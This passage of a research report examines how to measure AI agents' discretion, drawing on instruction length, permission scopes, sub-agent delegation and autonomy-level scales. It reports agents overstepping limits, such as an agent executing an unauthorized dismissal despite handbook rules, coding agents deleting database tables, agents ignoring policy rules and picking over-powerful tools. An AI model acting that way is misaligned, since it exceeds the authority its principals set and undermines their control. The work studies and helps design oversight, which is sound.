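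Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001) tested the idea on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for Americans with low incomes, in *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*. They collected the laws on Medicaid patients' care that 48 states enacted in 1995 and 1996, leaving out Nebraska, whose legislature has only one chamber, and Virginia, which passed several nearly identical copies of its bills. They then cut passages on other subjects and counted the new words. South Dakota added 216, California added 277,496, and the average was 24,681.

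Two of the bills show what a longer text can specify. Alaska's bill, at just over 600 words, requires the health department to design at least two managed care pilot projects in mainly urban areas, and lets the department decide which patients must take part. Massachusetts's bill has more than 3,000 words on similar projects. It specifies how to enroll people who are chronically ill, disabled or long unemployed, when to turn applicants away and how to notify possible clients.

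Huber and colleagues trust the measure because they read dozens of such laws, though they did not hand-code the full set of over 1.1 million words. Their results give the measure some indirect support, since word counts rose where legislators had more reason to want control. Outside the South, legislatures wrote more when both chambers opposed the governor's party, if legislators earned enough to spend time on drafting. In the main estimates, where legislators earned $30,000 a year, such opposition was associated with about 42,600 extra words, or about 17,100 if the legislature could veto agencies' rules. The pattern did not hold in the South, where the parties differed less on policy.

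### What makes the counts comparable

Medicaid suited the study for three reasons. All the states were dealing with the same issue, so the study did not have to compare health policy in one state with transport policy in another. The states also had a pressing need to act, because the program's annual payments had risen from $47.7 billion in 1987 to $152.9 billion in 1996, and the federal government had made it easier for them to change their programs. Finally, there was a conflict of interest. Without one, legislators have little reason to limit officials' discretion, and differences in length may reflect little more than drafting style.

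A law can also be long because it makes a large change in policy, rather than because it imposes tight control. Huber and colleagues therefore controlled for Medicaid spending per person, assuming that bigger programs generate more legislation. They also checked whether states wrote more if the 1994 elections had changed which party held power, and found no significant effect. These checks only partly solve the problem, since two states with equal spending can still pass reforms of very different sizes.

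They counted new words because some states reprint a whole law to change one line, while others publish only the change. The number of new words and the total number correlate at 0.83, but only the total depends on this convention. However, new words measure only the control a legislature added in two years, and older laws may already have tightly controlled South Dakota's officials. Counting new words can also mismeasure repeals. The one-sentence draft amendment of 1969, for example, would count as a small increase in control, although it gave the President more choice.

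### Where length could work for AI agents

No published study appears to measure an AI agent's discretion by the length of its instructions. The closest match to Medicaid would be many users giving the same task to the same product. Suppose a software company supplies one refund agent to 500 online shops, and each owner has to write instructions before switching it on. Each claim sets the shop's money against the customer's wishes. An owner who writes 600 words has probably settled more decisions than one who writes 60.

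There is some evidence that people lengthen instructions to restrict agents. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a survey in which 78% of developers said they had changed their rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding prohibitions.

If the company supplies a 400-word template, it is better to count the whole text in force. Counting only the words each owner adds, as in the Medicaid study, would miss owners who delete the template's restrictions. A template that everyone keeps adds the same number of words to each text, so including it leaves the ranking unchanged.

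The legislative veto result suggests another precaution. An owner who approves every refund herself has less need to write rules, so short instructions may go with tight control. Researchers should compare only shops with the same approval settings, and only agents that do the same task. A refund agent and a coding agent have even less in common than the 19 parliamentary democracies to which Huber and Shipan extended their work in *Deliberate Discretion*. Huber and Shipan found no single issue that all of those countries had to address at the same time, so they had to find another way to hold the subject constant.

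### Where length misleads

Bolton and Thrower object that page counts mainly measure constraints and may not capture how much authority a law delegates. Counting the words in the refund agent's instructions has the same problem. The 20 provisions contain 193 words, 81 of them in the eight provisions that grant a choice, but a plain word count counts all 193 as control. If the owner added "You may give regular customers refunds of any size," the count would rise by nine even though the agent would have more discretion.

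Instructions can also get shorter while discretion shrinks. If the owner replaced everything with "Ask me before you decide any claim," the text would be only seven words long and the agent would have almost no discretion. *Leximetrics* (2002), a paper that compares laws by word count, mentions the similar counterexample of a 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, a specific command that takes very few words.

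Extra words may also provide background instead of restricting the agent. Only about half the statements in the configuration files Zarzycki studied were rules, and in 52.7% of projects some of the rules concerned the instruction files themselves. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) found that eight of 12 projects' files included an overview of the code. These overviews restrict nothing, and they did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

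Some coding agents will write a configuration file on command, and Gloaguen and colleagues found that these files tend to be longer than the ones developers provide. Detailed laws take time and skill to write, which is why Huber and colleagues expected better-paid legislatures to produce more of them. Detailed instructions to an AI agent may require neither from their author, which weakens the analogy with statutes. A configuration file may also be long because it is old. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* cites a finding that these files grow by 226% on average over their lifetime, and that older instructions are less likely to disappear.

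The most misleading case is a short request that depends on a long set of standing rules. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) presents 65 office tasks for AI agents in fictional companies. The median request has 53 words, and a typical one asks the agent to deal with the day's unread emails according to the company handbook. The handbooks run from 20 to 124 pages and set out who may approve what, which thresholds apply and when the agent must stop. A researcher who counted only the words in the request would conclude that the agent was allowed to do nearly anything.

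### Whether agents follow longer instructions

Length could also matter if agents lose track of long texts. The evidence depends on whether researchers add more text or more rules.

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, measured how often Claude Code followed a single rule in 1,650 sessions, mostly varying the text around the rule. The rule required the agent to begin every function (a self-contained block of code) it wrote or changed with a short marker. With configuration files of 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines, the agent added the marker to 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7% and 64.0% of functions, respectively. Those differences could easily be chance, and a Bayesian analysis favored no effect of length by about ten to one. The task mattered far more, with compliance ranging from 45% when the agent reworked an existing sidebar to 84% when it built a button. Compliance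 also tended to fall as a session went on, though McMillan noticed this only after collecting the data.

The experiment is good evidence that an agent can follow a rule despite the text around it. But the marker is a very simple instruction, and the experiment scored only one rule, so it can't show whether an agent obeys all the rules in a long file.

Gloaguen and colleagues also found no clear link between a file's length and either the agent's success or its costs. The four coding agents they tested mostly followed the instructions in the files. For example, the agents used the tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Naming the tool takes only a word or two, but it largely determined whether the agents used it, which pages of overview would not have done.

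Models have more difficulty when rules are added. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models to write short essays that had to follow 10 to 160 rules, most of which required or banned particular words. The table shows the share of essays that met every rule.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 75% | 24% | 0% |
| Gemini Flash | 92% | 83% | 31% | 2% |
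| Claude Haiku | 85% | 59% | 12% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 73% | 45% | 10% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 59% | 35% | 9% | 1% |

Simple multiplication explains much of this decline. If a model follows each rule 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will follow all of 20 rules 36% of the time and all of 80 rules only 2% of the time. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to the fifth.

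Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, used harder rules, such as writing an exact number of paragraphs, and gave 15 models up to 12 at a time. Even the strongest, GPT-5.5, met all the rules less than half the time once there were seven. The average success rate on each rule fell more slowly, from about 72% with one rule to 41% with eight and 29% with 12. These rates imply that models met about 3.3 rules out of eight and 3.5 out of 12, so adding the last four rules barely increased the number met. The decline was much smaller for some models, such as Claude 4.7 Opus, whose success rate fell by only about 2% with each extra rule.

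Kutomanov (2026, *Instruction Capacity*) proposes expressing a model's limit as the number of rules it can follow. GPT-4o mini, an old model, could apply 37 or 38 word-replacement rules with 95% accuracy. Similar figures for current models might help coders flag instructions that are too long for the agent to follow, although replacing words is very different from judging refunds.

The kind of rule matters as well. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that helped people reflect. The agent averaged 3.8 sentences per turn when its prompt told it to avoid long responses, and 2.3 when a later prompt set a limit of two sentences. An instruction to challenge people, included in only one of the prompts, changed nothing. Compliance with even the two-sentence limit fell from 82% of replies early in a session to 62% after the fifteenth turn.

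Rules that tell an agent to hold back may be especially weak. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four coding agents on open-source projects' policies. Without reminders, the agents sometimes obeyed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI, but never obeyed rules to refuse the work or hand it over. They opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs. Quoting the prohibition to them raised the refusal rate to only 10% for one agent and left the other three at zero, so failing to read the policy was only part of the problem.

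Panavas and colleagues found similar failures with their handbooks. The best of 30 model configurations met every requirement in 36.2% of trials, and most did so in less than 25%. Newer models may do better. In one task, the handbook allowed dismissals only with written authorization from either of two named people. A vice president who was not one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every trial the researchers examined, in one case after looking for the authorization and finding none.

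The agent had no authority to carry out the dismissal, so the handbook reduced the agent's designed discretion but not its actual discretion. A word count can therefore measure designed discretion at most, however well it predicts hand-coded scores.

### A rule for using length

The following procedure is an untested adaptation. Researchers should use word counts only to rank texts that are in the same language and give the same task to the same product under the same approval settings. They should count the words of every rule in the operator's standing instructions, leaving out background, references and repeated rules. They should rank machine-written texts separately.

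Grants should stay in the count because removing them would take much of the hand coding that the shortcut avoids. A search for "you may" would find only three of the refund agent's eight grants. If some owners write many more grants than others, the check against hand coding should reveal this.

For that check, two people should first code about 50 randomly chosen texts and calculate the share of listed decisions that each text leaves open. This share is a better standard than the discretion index, which is unreliable for very short instructions. The researchers should then rank the texts by length and by the share of open decisions, and correlate the two rankings. Length is a useful proxy only if the correlation is strongly negative, meaning that longer texts leave fewer decisions open.

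A correlation of -0.7 would be a reasonable minimum, though any cutoff is a matter of judgment. At that level, length accounts for about half the variation in the hand-coded ranks. If the correlation is measured on 50 texts, its true value could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.5 to -0.8. A correlation of -0.7 may be good enough to compare the averages of two large groups, such as 250 jewelry shops and 250 clothes shops, but it is too weak to show which of two particular agents has more discretion. If the correlation is weaker than -0.7, researchers can check whether the number of rules predicts the ranks better than the number of words, and return to hand coding if it doesn't. They should repeat the check if the product starts to offer a template or write instructions for its users, since either could lengthen the texts without restricting the agents.

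## Measuring what an agent's permissions and tools let it do

If two shops give their refund agents the same 20 provisions, both agents get the same scores on every measure based on the text, even if one can only fill in a refund form and the other can log in to the shop's bank account. To capture that difference, a researcher has to measure each agent's permission scope, which is the tools, data and operations its software settings allow it to use.

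### How permissions work

Developers usually combine several kinds of control:

- A tool list determines which tools the agent can call. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to other software.
- Allow and deny rules sort individual actions. An agent may run an allowed command on its own, can't run a denied one, and often has to ask about the rest.
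- Access tokens are digital passes to outside services. Under OAuth, a common standard, a user can let a program act for her without revealing her password. The token's scope, such as "read calendar," limits what the program can do.
- An isolated environment is a closed-off part of a computer, in which the agent can reach only the files and networks that someone has made available.
- Delegation settings determine what a sub-agent, which does part of another agent's task, receives from its parent.

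*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a permission, which covers a specific operation or kind of access, from an approval, in which a person confirms a sensitive operation. The refund agent has permission to pay claims up to $100 but needs the owner's approval to pay $130.

A government agency's jurisdiction is the set of people and subjects it may deal with, and its legal powers are the things it may do to them. In the invented Workplace Solvents Act, the Secretary of Labor's jurisdiction covers solvents in workplace air, and the powers include setting limits and waiving a violator's first fine. For an AI agent, jurisdiction corresponds to the resources it can reach, and powers correspond to the operations it can perform on them.

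The comparison is weaker when an agent oversteps its authority. A court can strike down a rule that exceeds an agency's powers, but an AI agent's unauthorized action goes through if the software settings are too broad. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that having a tool doesn't imply permission to use it. A research agent may be able to send a valid order to a stockbroker even though its principal has forbidden it to trade.

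Tokens often cause this mismatch. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send one summary to Alice. The agent gets a credential for sending mail, and the mail service checks only that the credential is valid. Each step verifies something, but none limits the agent to sending that one summary to Alice. Ibrahim and Li add that a token's contents stay fixed after a service issues it, even if circumstances change.

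### The authorized set of actions

An agent's action space, A, is the set of actions it can carry out given its permission scope. The delegation envelope, D, is the subset of A that meets the four conditions on meaning, evidence, procedure and institutional rules, so the agent may take those actions alone. It must ask before taking any other action in A.

*Toward a Science of Intent* gives the example of an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting moves. The agent may act alone if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare rises by no more than $200. It must use flight data less than 15 minutes old. It may hold a fare and draft a message to the traveler, but it needs approval to buy the ticket. If one login to the booking system allows both holding and buying, buying is in A but not in D.

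The paper also proves that if a principal tightens any of the four conditions and changes nothing else, D shrinks or stays the same. A good measure of authority should behave the same way, but the discretion index can rise when an agency loses a power. The proof doesn't cover revisions that also add tools or roles.

D needs rules about sequences of actions as well as single actions. For example, a company may let an employee draft payment instructions and approve payments, but forbid her to do both for the same payment. Checking each action separately would miss a violation of this rule.

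### Authority passed to sub-agents

Parents should not be able to give sub-agents more authority than they have themselves. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, states this as a containment rule: everything a sub-agent is permitted to do must lie within what its parent delegated. For a refund agent, its helper and the helper's own helper, the rule is

A₃ ⊆ A₂ ⊆ A₁

where each set contains the actions open to one agent. Authority can shrink along the chain but cannot grow. If several parties set hard limits, the agent may do only what all of them allow. For example, if the shop owner permits refunds of up to $100 and the payment company permits $80, the limit is $80.

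When containment holds, sub-agents add no new kinds of action, so a coder can score the parent alone. But sub-agents can still multiply the amounts. Wei and Xiong observe that two agents each permitted to make one purchase will buy two things. If the refund agent gave each of three helpers its own $500 daily cap, the shop could pay out $1,500 a day. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes avoiding this by counting everything sub-agents hold against one budget that they share with their parent. Coders should record whether each limit is shared this way.

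Coders should also check that containment holds in practice. Wei and Xiong note that in A2A, a protocol through which agents from different companies work together, a signed card establishes who an agent claims to be but doesn't limit the authority that others pass to it. A helper may also have its own logins. The coder then has to list what all the agents can do together. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by different agents can combine. For example, if one agent can read customers' addresses and another can edit the shop's website, together they can publish the addresses, which neither could do alone.

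### Why counting tools or rules fails

A count of tools can rank agents in the wrong order. An agent with twelve read-only tools can only look things up, while an agent whose one tool is an unrestricted command line can run any program on the computer, and so read, change, delete or send whatever the computer can reach.

Tool counts mislead even when the tools are similar. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with an older type of token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project its user can access. The user in the paper's worked example has 50 projects, so if every tool works in each, the assistant has about 2,000 combinations of tool and project. To summarize the open issues in one project, it needs two of them, both read-only. Limiting the token to that project would leave about 40 combinations without changing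 the number of tools.

An agent can also use the same tool for both wanted and unwanted actions. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) discuss a test task in which an agent has to raise a rent payment after reading the landlord's notice. It could use the same tool to redirect a different payment to a stranger's account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore sets limits at several levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs one, which recipient or amount it may specify, how much data comes back, and what sub-agents receive.

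*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 public MCP tools. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code, made up 14.3% of the tools but 45.4% of downloads. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of downloads for tools that change something, rather than read or analyze it, rose from 27% to 65%. Download figures covered only about a fifth of the software packages that supply these tools, and many downloads may come from developers trying things out. These figures suggest that action spaces are growing, but they don't measure what any particular agent can do.

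### Listing resources, operations and consequences

A better measure starts from what the agent can affect. The following procedure is an adaptation that nobody appears to have tested:

1. List every resource the agent can reach, including through saved logins.
2. List the operations it can perform on each resource.
3. Mark whether someone could undo each operation and whether it affects anyone outside the business.
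4. Record any limits on amounts, and note operations that are riskier in combination.

Measuring what an agent can do is the first step and the easiest to get wrong. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) defines effective authority as what an agent can cause given its combined tools, credentials, reach and enforced controls. In one case it describes, three developers had turned off approvals for their coding agents on computers that also held credentials for live company databases. Two of the agents deleted tables from those databases. The deletions were authorized and the tables were temporary, so no harm resulted, but nothing would have stopped the agents from deleting a critical table, and no single setting revealed this. The authors work for a security company and present the case as an illustration, not as evidence of how common the problem is.

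Suppose the shop owner has two more agents: a sales reporter with twelve read-only tools, and a website fixer with one tool, an unrestricted command line on the owner's laptop. Saved logins on the laptop give access to all the shop's accounts. For simplicity, the table leaves out the laptop's other files and the wider internet.

| Resource | Can the shop undo changes? | Sales reporter | Website fixer |
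|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | No | Read | Read, change, delete |
| Stock list | Yes | Read | Read, change, delete |
| Refunds sheet | Yes | Read | Read, change, delete |
| Website | Yes | Read | Read, change, delete |
| Customer email | No | None | Read, send |
| Payment account | No | None | Read, pay |

The reporter's 12 tools allow only four different operations, all of which only read data. The fixer's one tool allows 16, four of which the shop could not undo: changing sales records, deleting them, sending an email and making a payment.

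Weights can turn the list into one number. Sharma and colleagues give an action a weight of 1 if it is reversible and affects only the user, 3 if it is reversible but affects others, 9 if it is permanent and affects only the user, and 27 if it is permanent and affects others or moves money. Customers see the website, so changing it and deleting it each get a 3. The reporter scores 4. The fixer scores 88, the sum of 6 for reading, 4 for the stock list and refunds sheet, 6 for the website, 18 for the sales records, and 54 for emails and payments.

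Parkinson and colleagues suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering, which means changing settings or other people's access. If all ten of the fixer's other operations count as writing, the fixer scores 36. That is nine times the reporter's score, compared with 22 times under the other set of weights. Both sets rank the agents correctly, but the size of the gap is arbitrary, so it is safer to publish the number of operations, and how many are permanent, alongside any weighted score.

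Both sets of weights also give reading a low weight, although nobody can undo a leak of customers' emails. Parkinson and colleagues address this with a scheme that forbids an agent to have all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change things outside. The website fixer has all three, because it can read strangers' emails, see customers' details and send messages.

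Suppose the owner moves the fixer into an isolated environment that contains only the website's files. The fixer still has one tool, the same command line, but it can perform only three operations instead of 16. None of the three is permanent, and the fixer's weighted score falls from 88 to 7.

The list can also show how much authority a task doesn't need. Sharma and colleagues measure *over-privilege leakage*, the weighted share of unneeded actions that a safeguard still allows. If the fixer needs only to read and change the website, the weights of the unneeded operations add up to 84. On the laptop it can do all of them, so leakage is 100%. In the isolated environment it can do only one, deleting the website, so leakage is 3/84, or about 4%. Sharma and colleagues also report the share of needed actions that get through, because a safeguard that blocked everything would have zero leakage.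 Their method tests individual tool calls, which is more precise than this table but requires someone to decide which calls each task needs.

### What people allow in Claude Code

With manual permissions, Claude Code asks its user before it runs most command-line (shell) commands. Users can write allow-rules to let it run some commands without asking. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule as of June 2026. It says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% had essentially equivalent rules, such as one allowing any use of Python. A Python program can do almost anything the command line can.

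It is unclear from the article whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. If they are shares of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent almost unlimited use of the command line. If they are shares of the rule writers, about 24% of active users did. Permission checks were off at the start of 25% of interactive sessions.

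Written rules can greatly understate the authority a user has granted. A file with one line allowing Python looks stricter than a file with 30 lines that each allow one harmless command, but it grants far more authority. If a session starts with checks off, the agent doesn't have to ask permission, so the allow-rules make no difference. The rules can also overstate the agent's authority in auto mode, in which an automated checker reviews the agent's actions and Claude Code ignores the broadest allow-rules. Coders should therefore record the mode as well as the rules.

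The figures describe one product, and Anthropic published them to support changing the default from manual permissions to auto mode. They also don't show what each agent could reach. Some of the sessions without checks may have run in isolated environments, where permission to run any command might let an agent do very little.

### What an agent may do and what it will do

People and ordinary software leave most of their permissions unused. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of cloud services in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and an earlier study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for AI agents.

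Two agents with identical permissions may use them very differently. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Parkinson et al., 2026) tested eleven models on tasks for which a less powerful tool was enough. Six of the models chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases, while others, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and GPT-5.2, did so in under 10%. Agents were more likely to use a powerful tool after a weaker one had failed.

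A model's training may also prevent it from making a choice that its principal has allowed. *Behavioural feasible set* defines its title term as the range of recommendations a model can produce after its vendor has trained it to be safe and honest. A business can use prompts to shift the model's recommendations within this range but cannot widen the range.

The paper defines the range by how far a model's answers can move from their usual pattern. Suppose a model picks its usual option with probability p₀. Before a majority of its answers can favor the other option, the pattern has to move by at least

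½ ln[1 / (4p₀(1 - p₀))]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the usual pattern and an even split, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is 0.51 when p₀ is 0.90 and 1.61 when p₀ is 0.99, so a model that nearly always gives the same answer is much harder to move to an even split. The vendor's training limits this distance, but outsiders can't observe the limit.

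The paper therefore tested how often pressure changed the models' recommendations. It used 20 business dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a more commercial one. In one, contamination at a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can halt production or continue while monitoring the contamination. Each dilemma had a neutral version and three versions that added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. Each model answered every version 50 times. For each model, the table covers the dilemmas in which it chose the cautious option at least half the time in the neutral version.

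| Model | Cases in which pressure reversed the majority |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B before alignment training | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B after alignment training | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The contrast between the two versions of Llama is less clear than it looks. Before alignment training, the model chose the cautious option only 58% of the time on average in these dilemmas, so a small shift was enough to reverse the majority. The prompts were also deliberately simple, so the results don't prove the paper's claim that better prompting can't solve the problem. The models were small and are now old, and they gave advice without using tools. Still, the same pressure had very different effects on different vendors' models, so a business's choice of vendor may affect which of the options it grants an agent the agent ever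 uses.

A measure of permissions should include every action the settings allow, even those the current model never takes, because a replacement model might take them. Researchers can record the model's version and its observed behavior separately.

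## Comparing discretion scores with levels of autonomy

Most people who rate AI agents give each one a level on a short scale instead of counting provisions or listing permissions. A higher level usually means less human involvement. Levels are quick to assign and easy to explain, but they measure something other than discretion, so one agent can have a higher level than another but a lower discretion score.

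### What the older scales rank

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remote-controlled underwater vehicles and ranked ten ways to divide a job between a person and a computer. At the lowest level, the person makes the whole decision. At a middle level, the computer acts if the person approves. At the highest level, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

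The best-known levels of autonomy are for cars. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering association SAE that is usually called J3016, has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation), based on how the driver and the car share the driving. At level 2 the driver must supervise the system. At level 3 the car does all the driving but may ask a person to take over, and at level 4 it can reach a safe stop by itself. Level 5 removes the limits on where the system works, and the 2026 edition describes it as automated driving in all conditions in which humans can drive.

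A car's level depends on the roles its designers intended. A driver who stops watching the road still has the role of driver, and a level 4 test car is still level 4 even when a test driver sits ready to intervene. The levels therefore resemble designed discretion more than actual discretion.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, ranks AI agents by the role of the user.

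| Level | User's role | How the work is shared |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and decides; the agent helps on request |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and the user gives feedback and preferences |
| L4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when it needs approval, such as for risky steps |
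| L5 | Observer | The agent works alone; the user can watch or shut it down |

The paper illustrates every level with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI), so only the user's part changes between levels. At L1, the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At L3, the agent draws up the research plan and the user comments on it.

### Scales from 2026

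Some other scales also depend on the agent's abilities. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) has six levels, and an agent reaches the fourth, L3, only if it can decide when to hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses this scale to place its own agents at L2. They sent emails, ran commands and managed files by themselves, but could not reliably recognize when to defer to their owners. The lack of this skill put them at a low level without any reduction in their authority.

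*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers at ExxonMobil, proposes separate scales for what an agent can do (C1 to C5) and what the company allows it to do (A1 to A5). A capable agent can then have a low allowed level, just as an experienced employee may still need someone else's signature. The engineers expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

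Their allowed levels still combine human control with the scope of the work. From A1 to A5, control loosens while the scope grows from a single task to the whole organization. An agent that does one small job with nobody watching therefore has no obvious place on the scale. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, includes another with the same problem, in which level 1 is a single automated task, level 2 is a range of tasks, and level 5 is every task without oversight.

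*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) rates autonomy separately from "agency," meaning what the agent can perceive and affect. It uses the five user roles for autonomy and adds five levels of agency. An agent at agency level 1 can only reason about what someone gives it, one at level 3 can look up information, and one at level 5 can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. A "Supertool" has high agency but acts only when a person triggers each step. An "Autonomous Monitor" runs by itself but can only read, for example to scan new laws and post summaries.

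*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* also defines autonomy separately from permission to act. On its scale, an A2 agent needs approval before any consequential action, an A3 agent can take such actions alone within set bounds, and an A4 agent can also delegate to others.

### Ratings from code, documents and tool calls

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Cihon, Stein and colleagues, describes how to rate agents without running them. Three researchers inspected the code of ten applications built with AutoGen, a free framework for making agents, and rated five attributes as lower, middle or higher. Two attributes, the actions an agent can take and the computing environment it runs in, concern impact. The other three concern oversight: how agents' interactions unfold and end, whether they consult a person, and whether anyone can see what they are doing. A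 single setting often determines the rating. For example, AutoGen's setting for human input can be "always," "terminate" or "never," and "never" gets the highest autonomy rating.

The raters' agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.64 overall. It was 0.65 on whether the agent consults a person but only 0.30 on the actions it can take, partly because developers can add tools that the framework's settings don't show. The paper's three ratings also can't determine whether an agent that needs approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs it after every mouse click, a question the paper raises.

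Keeping the attributes separate shows differences that a single level would hide. Of the ten applications, GPT-Academic can run any code in an unconstrained environment but always consults a person, while AutoTx has preset tools in a protected environment and never consults anyone. GPT-Academic therefore ranks as more autonomous on both measures of impact, and AutoTx ranks as more autonomous on human involvement.

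*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) rated finished products instead of code. It documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with developers, without running tests, and assigned autonomy levels based on the user's role. Chat assistants were mostly at L1 to L3, and browser agents, which operate websites, were at L4 or L5. Agents that businesses build on workflow platforms were often at L1 or L2 during design and at L3 to L5 in use.

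Many products operate at more than one level of autonomy. Ordinary chat is L1, but the "deep research" mode of the same product can be L3 to L5. Two products at the same level can also differ greatly in scope. HubSpot's Breeze agents reach L5 when an event triggers them automatically, but they work mainly with a company's own databases and tools, while Perplexity's Comet, rated L4 to L5, acts on other people's websites.

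The largest set of ratings covers individual actions. In February 2026, Anthropic had Claude rate 998,481 tool calls for autonomy and for risk, each on a scale from 1 to 10. A tool call is a single use of a tool by an agent. A low autonomy rating meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one meant that it was operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their ratings.

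| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Routine checks that systems are working | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Responding to fire emergencies | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| Putting fixes into live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 2.9 | 4.8 |

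Agents that send reminders score almost as high as agents that trade cryptocurrency, although trading normally involves far more decisions. The most likely explanation is that both kinds of agent run without anyone present, and that this strongly affects the ratings. The group names alone aren't enough to confirm this, since a trading agent might follow a strict formula.

Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each score so that it could take account of things the researchers had not anticipated. Anthropic advises using the scores to compare actions, not as precise measurements. Privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the data by hand, though they checked the method on internal data where they could. Claude had access to each call and its surrounding context, but not to any later review in a customer's own software, and it could not distinguish real actions from tests. Agents that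 make many calls in a row, such as coding agents, carry more weight in the sample.

### Four differences from an index

Autonomy levels and discretion scores differ first in what they describe. Depending on the scale, a level may describe a product, one of its modes, a particular deployment or a single action. A discretion score describes a text, such as the agent's instructions. If two shops give the same refund agent different instructions, a scale that rates products puts both at the same level, but their discretion scores can differ.

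Autonomy levels and discretion scores also differ in the arithmetic they allow. The levels are on an *ordinal* scale, which shows order but not distance, so L4 is above L2 but can't be called twice as autonomous. A *ratio* scale has equal units and a true zero. The delegation ratio, r, is on a ratio scale, because a text with an r of 0.40 grants a choice in twice as large a share of its provisions as one with 0.20. The discretion index, d, also has a true zero, but that doesn't make it a ratio measure of discretion itself, as the one-sentence draft amendment's score of 1.00 shows.

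Neither discretion scores nor levels of autonomy reliably separate scope from supervision. The user-role levels cover only supervision, and the ExxonMobil levels merge the two. The index's constraint ratio k counts a ban on gift card refunds, which limits scope, the same as a duty to get approval, which is supervision. Safin and Balta's pair of scales separates scope from supervision better than either approach.

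One number can also hide changes that cancel out. If the shop owner rewrote her 20 provisions so that six granted a choice instead of eight, and only two types of constraint remained instead of five, d would be 0.30 × 12/14, or 0.26, as before. Publishing r and k exposes the change, but a level often has no component figures to publish. Both approaches miss some changes. If the owner raised the refund ceiling from $100 to $10,000, the agent would still be at L4 and d would still be 0.26.

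### Two agents that change places

Suppose a payments agent pays the shop's rent, wages and insurance, with the dates, amounts and accounts all fixed, and nobody watches it. Its ten provisions leave it no choices, and its one constraint is that it must log each payment. A design agent has the open-ended task of increasing sales on the shop's website. Six of its ten provisions give it a choice, but it needs the owner's approval for each step, has a budget of $300 and must report every week.

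| | Payments agent | Design agent |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions that grant a choice | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Types of constraint | 1 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
| Discretion index | 0 | 0.47 |
| Level by user's role | L5 | L4 at most |
| Level in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* | A3 | A2 |
| Agency level in Safin and Balta | L5 | L4 |

The design agent has more discretion, but the payments agent ranks higher on all three level scales. The design agent's exact user-role level is debatable, because it plans the work like an L3 agent but needs permission like an L1 agent, though either way it is below L5. The payments agent reaches the top of both of Safin and Balta's scales, which makes it one of their "Transformative Agents," although it never decides anything. Their definition of agency includes what an agent can affect, and money transfers are hard to undo.

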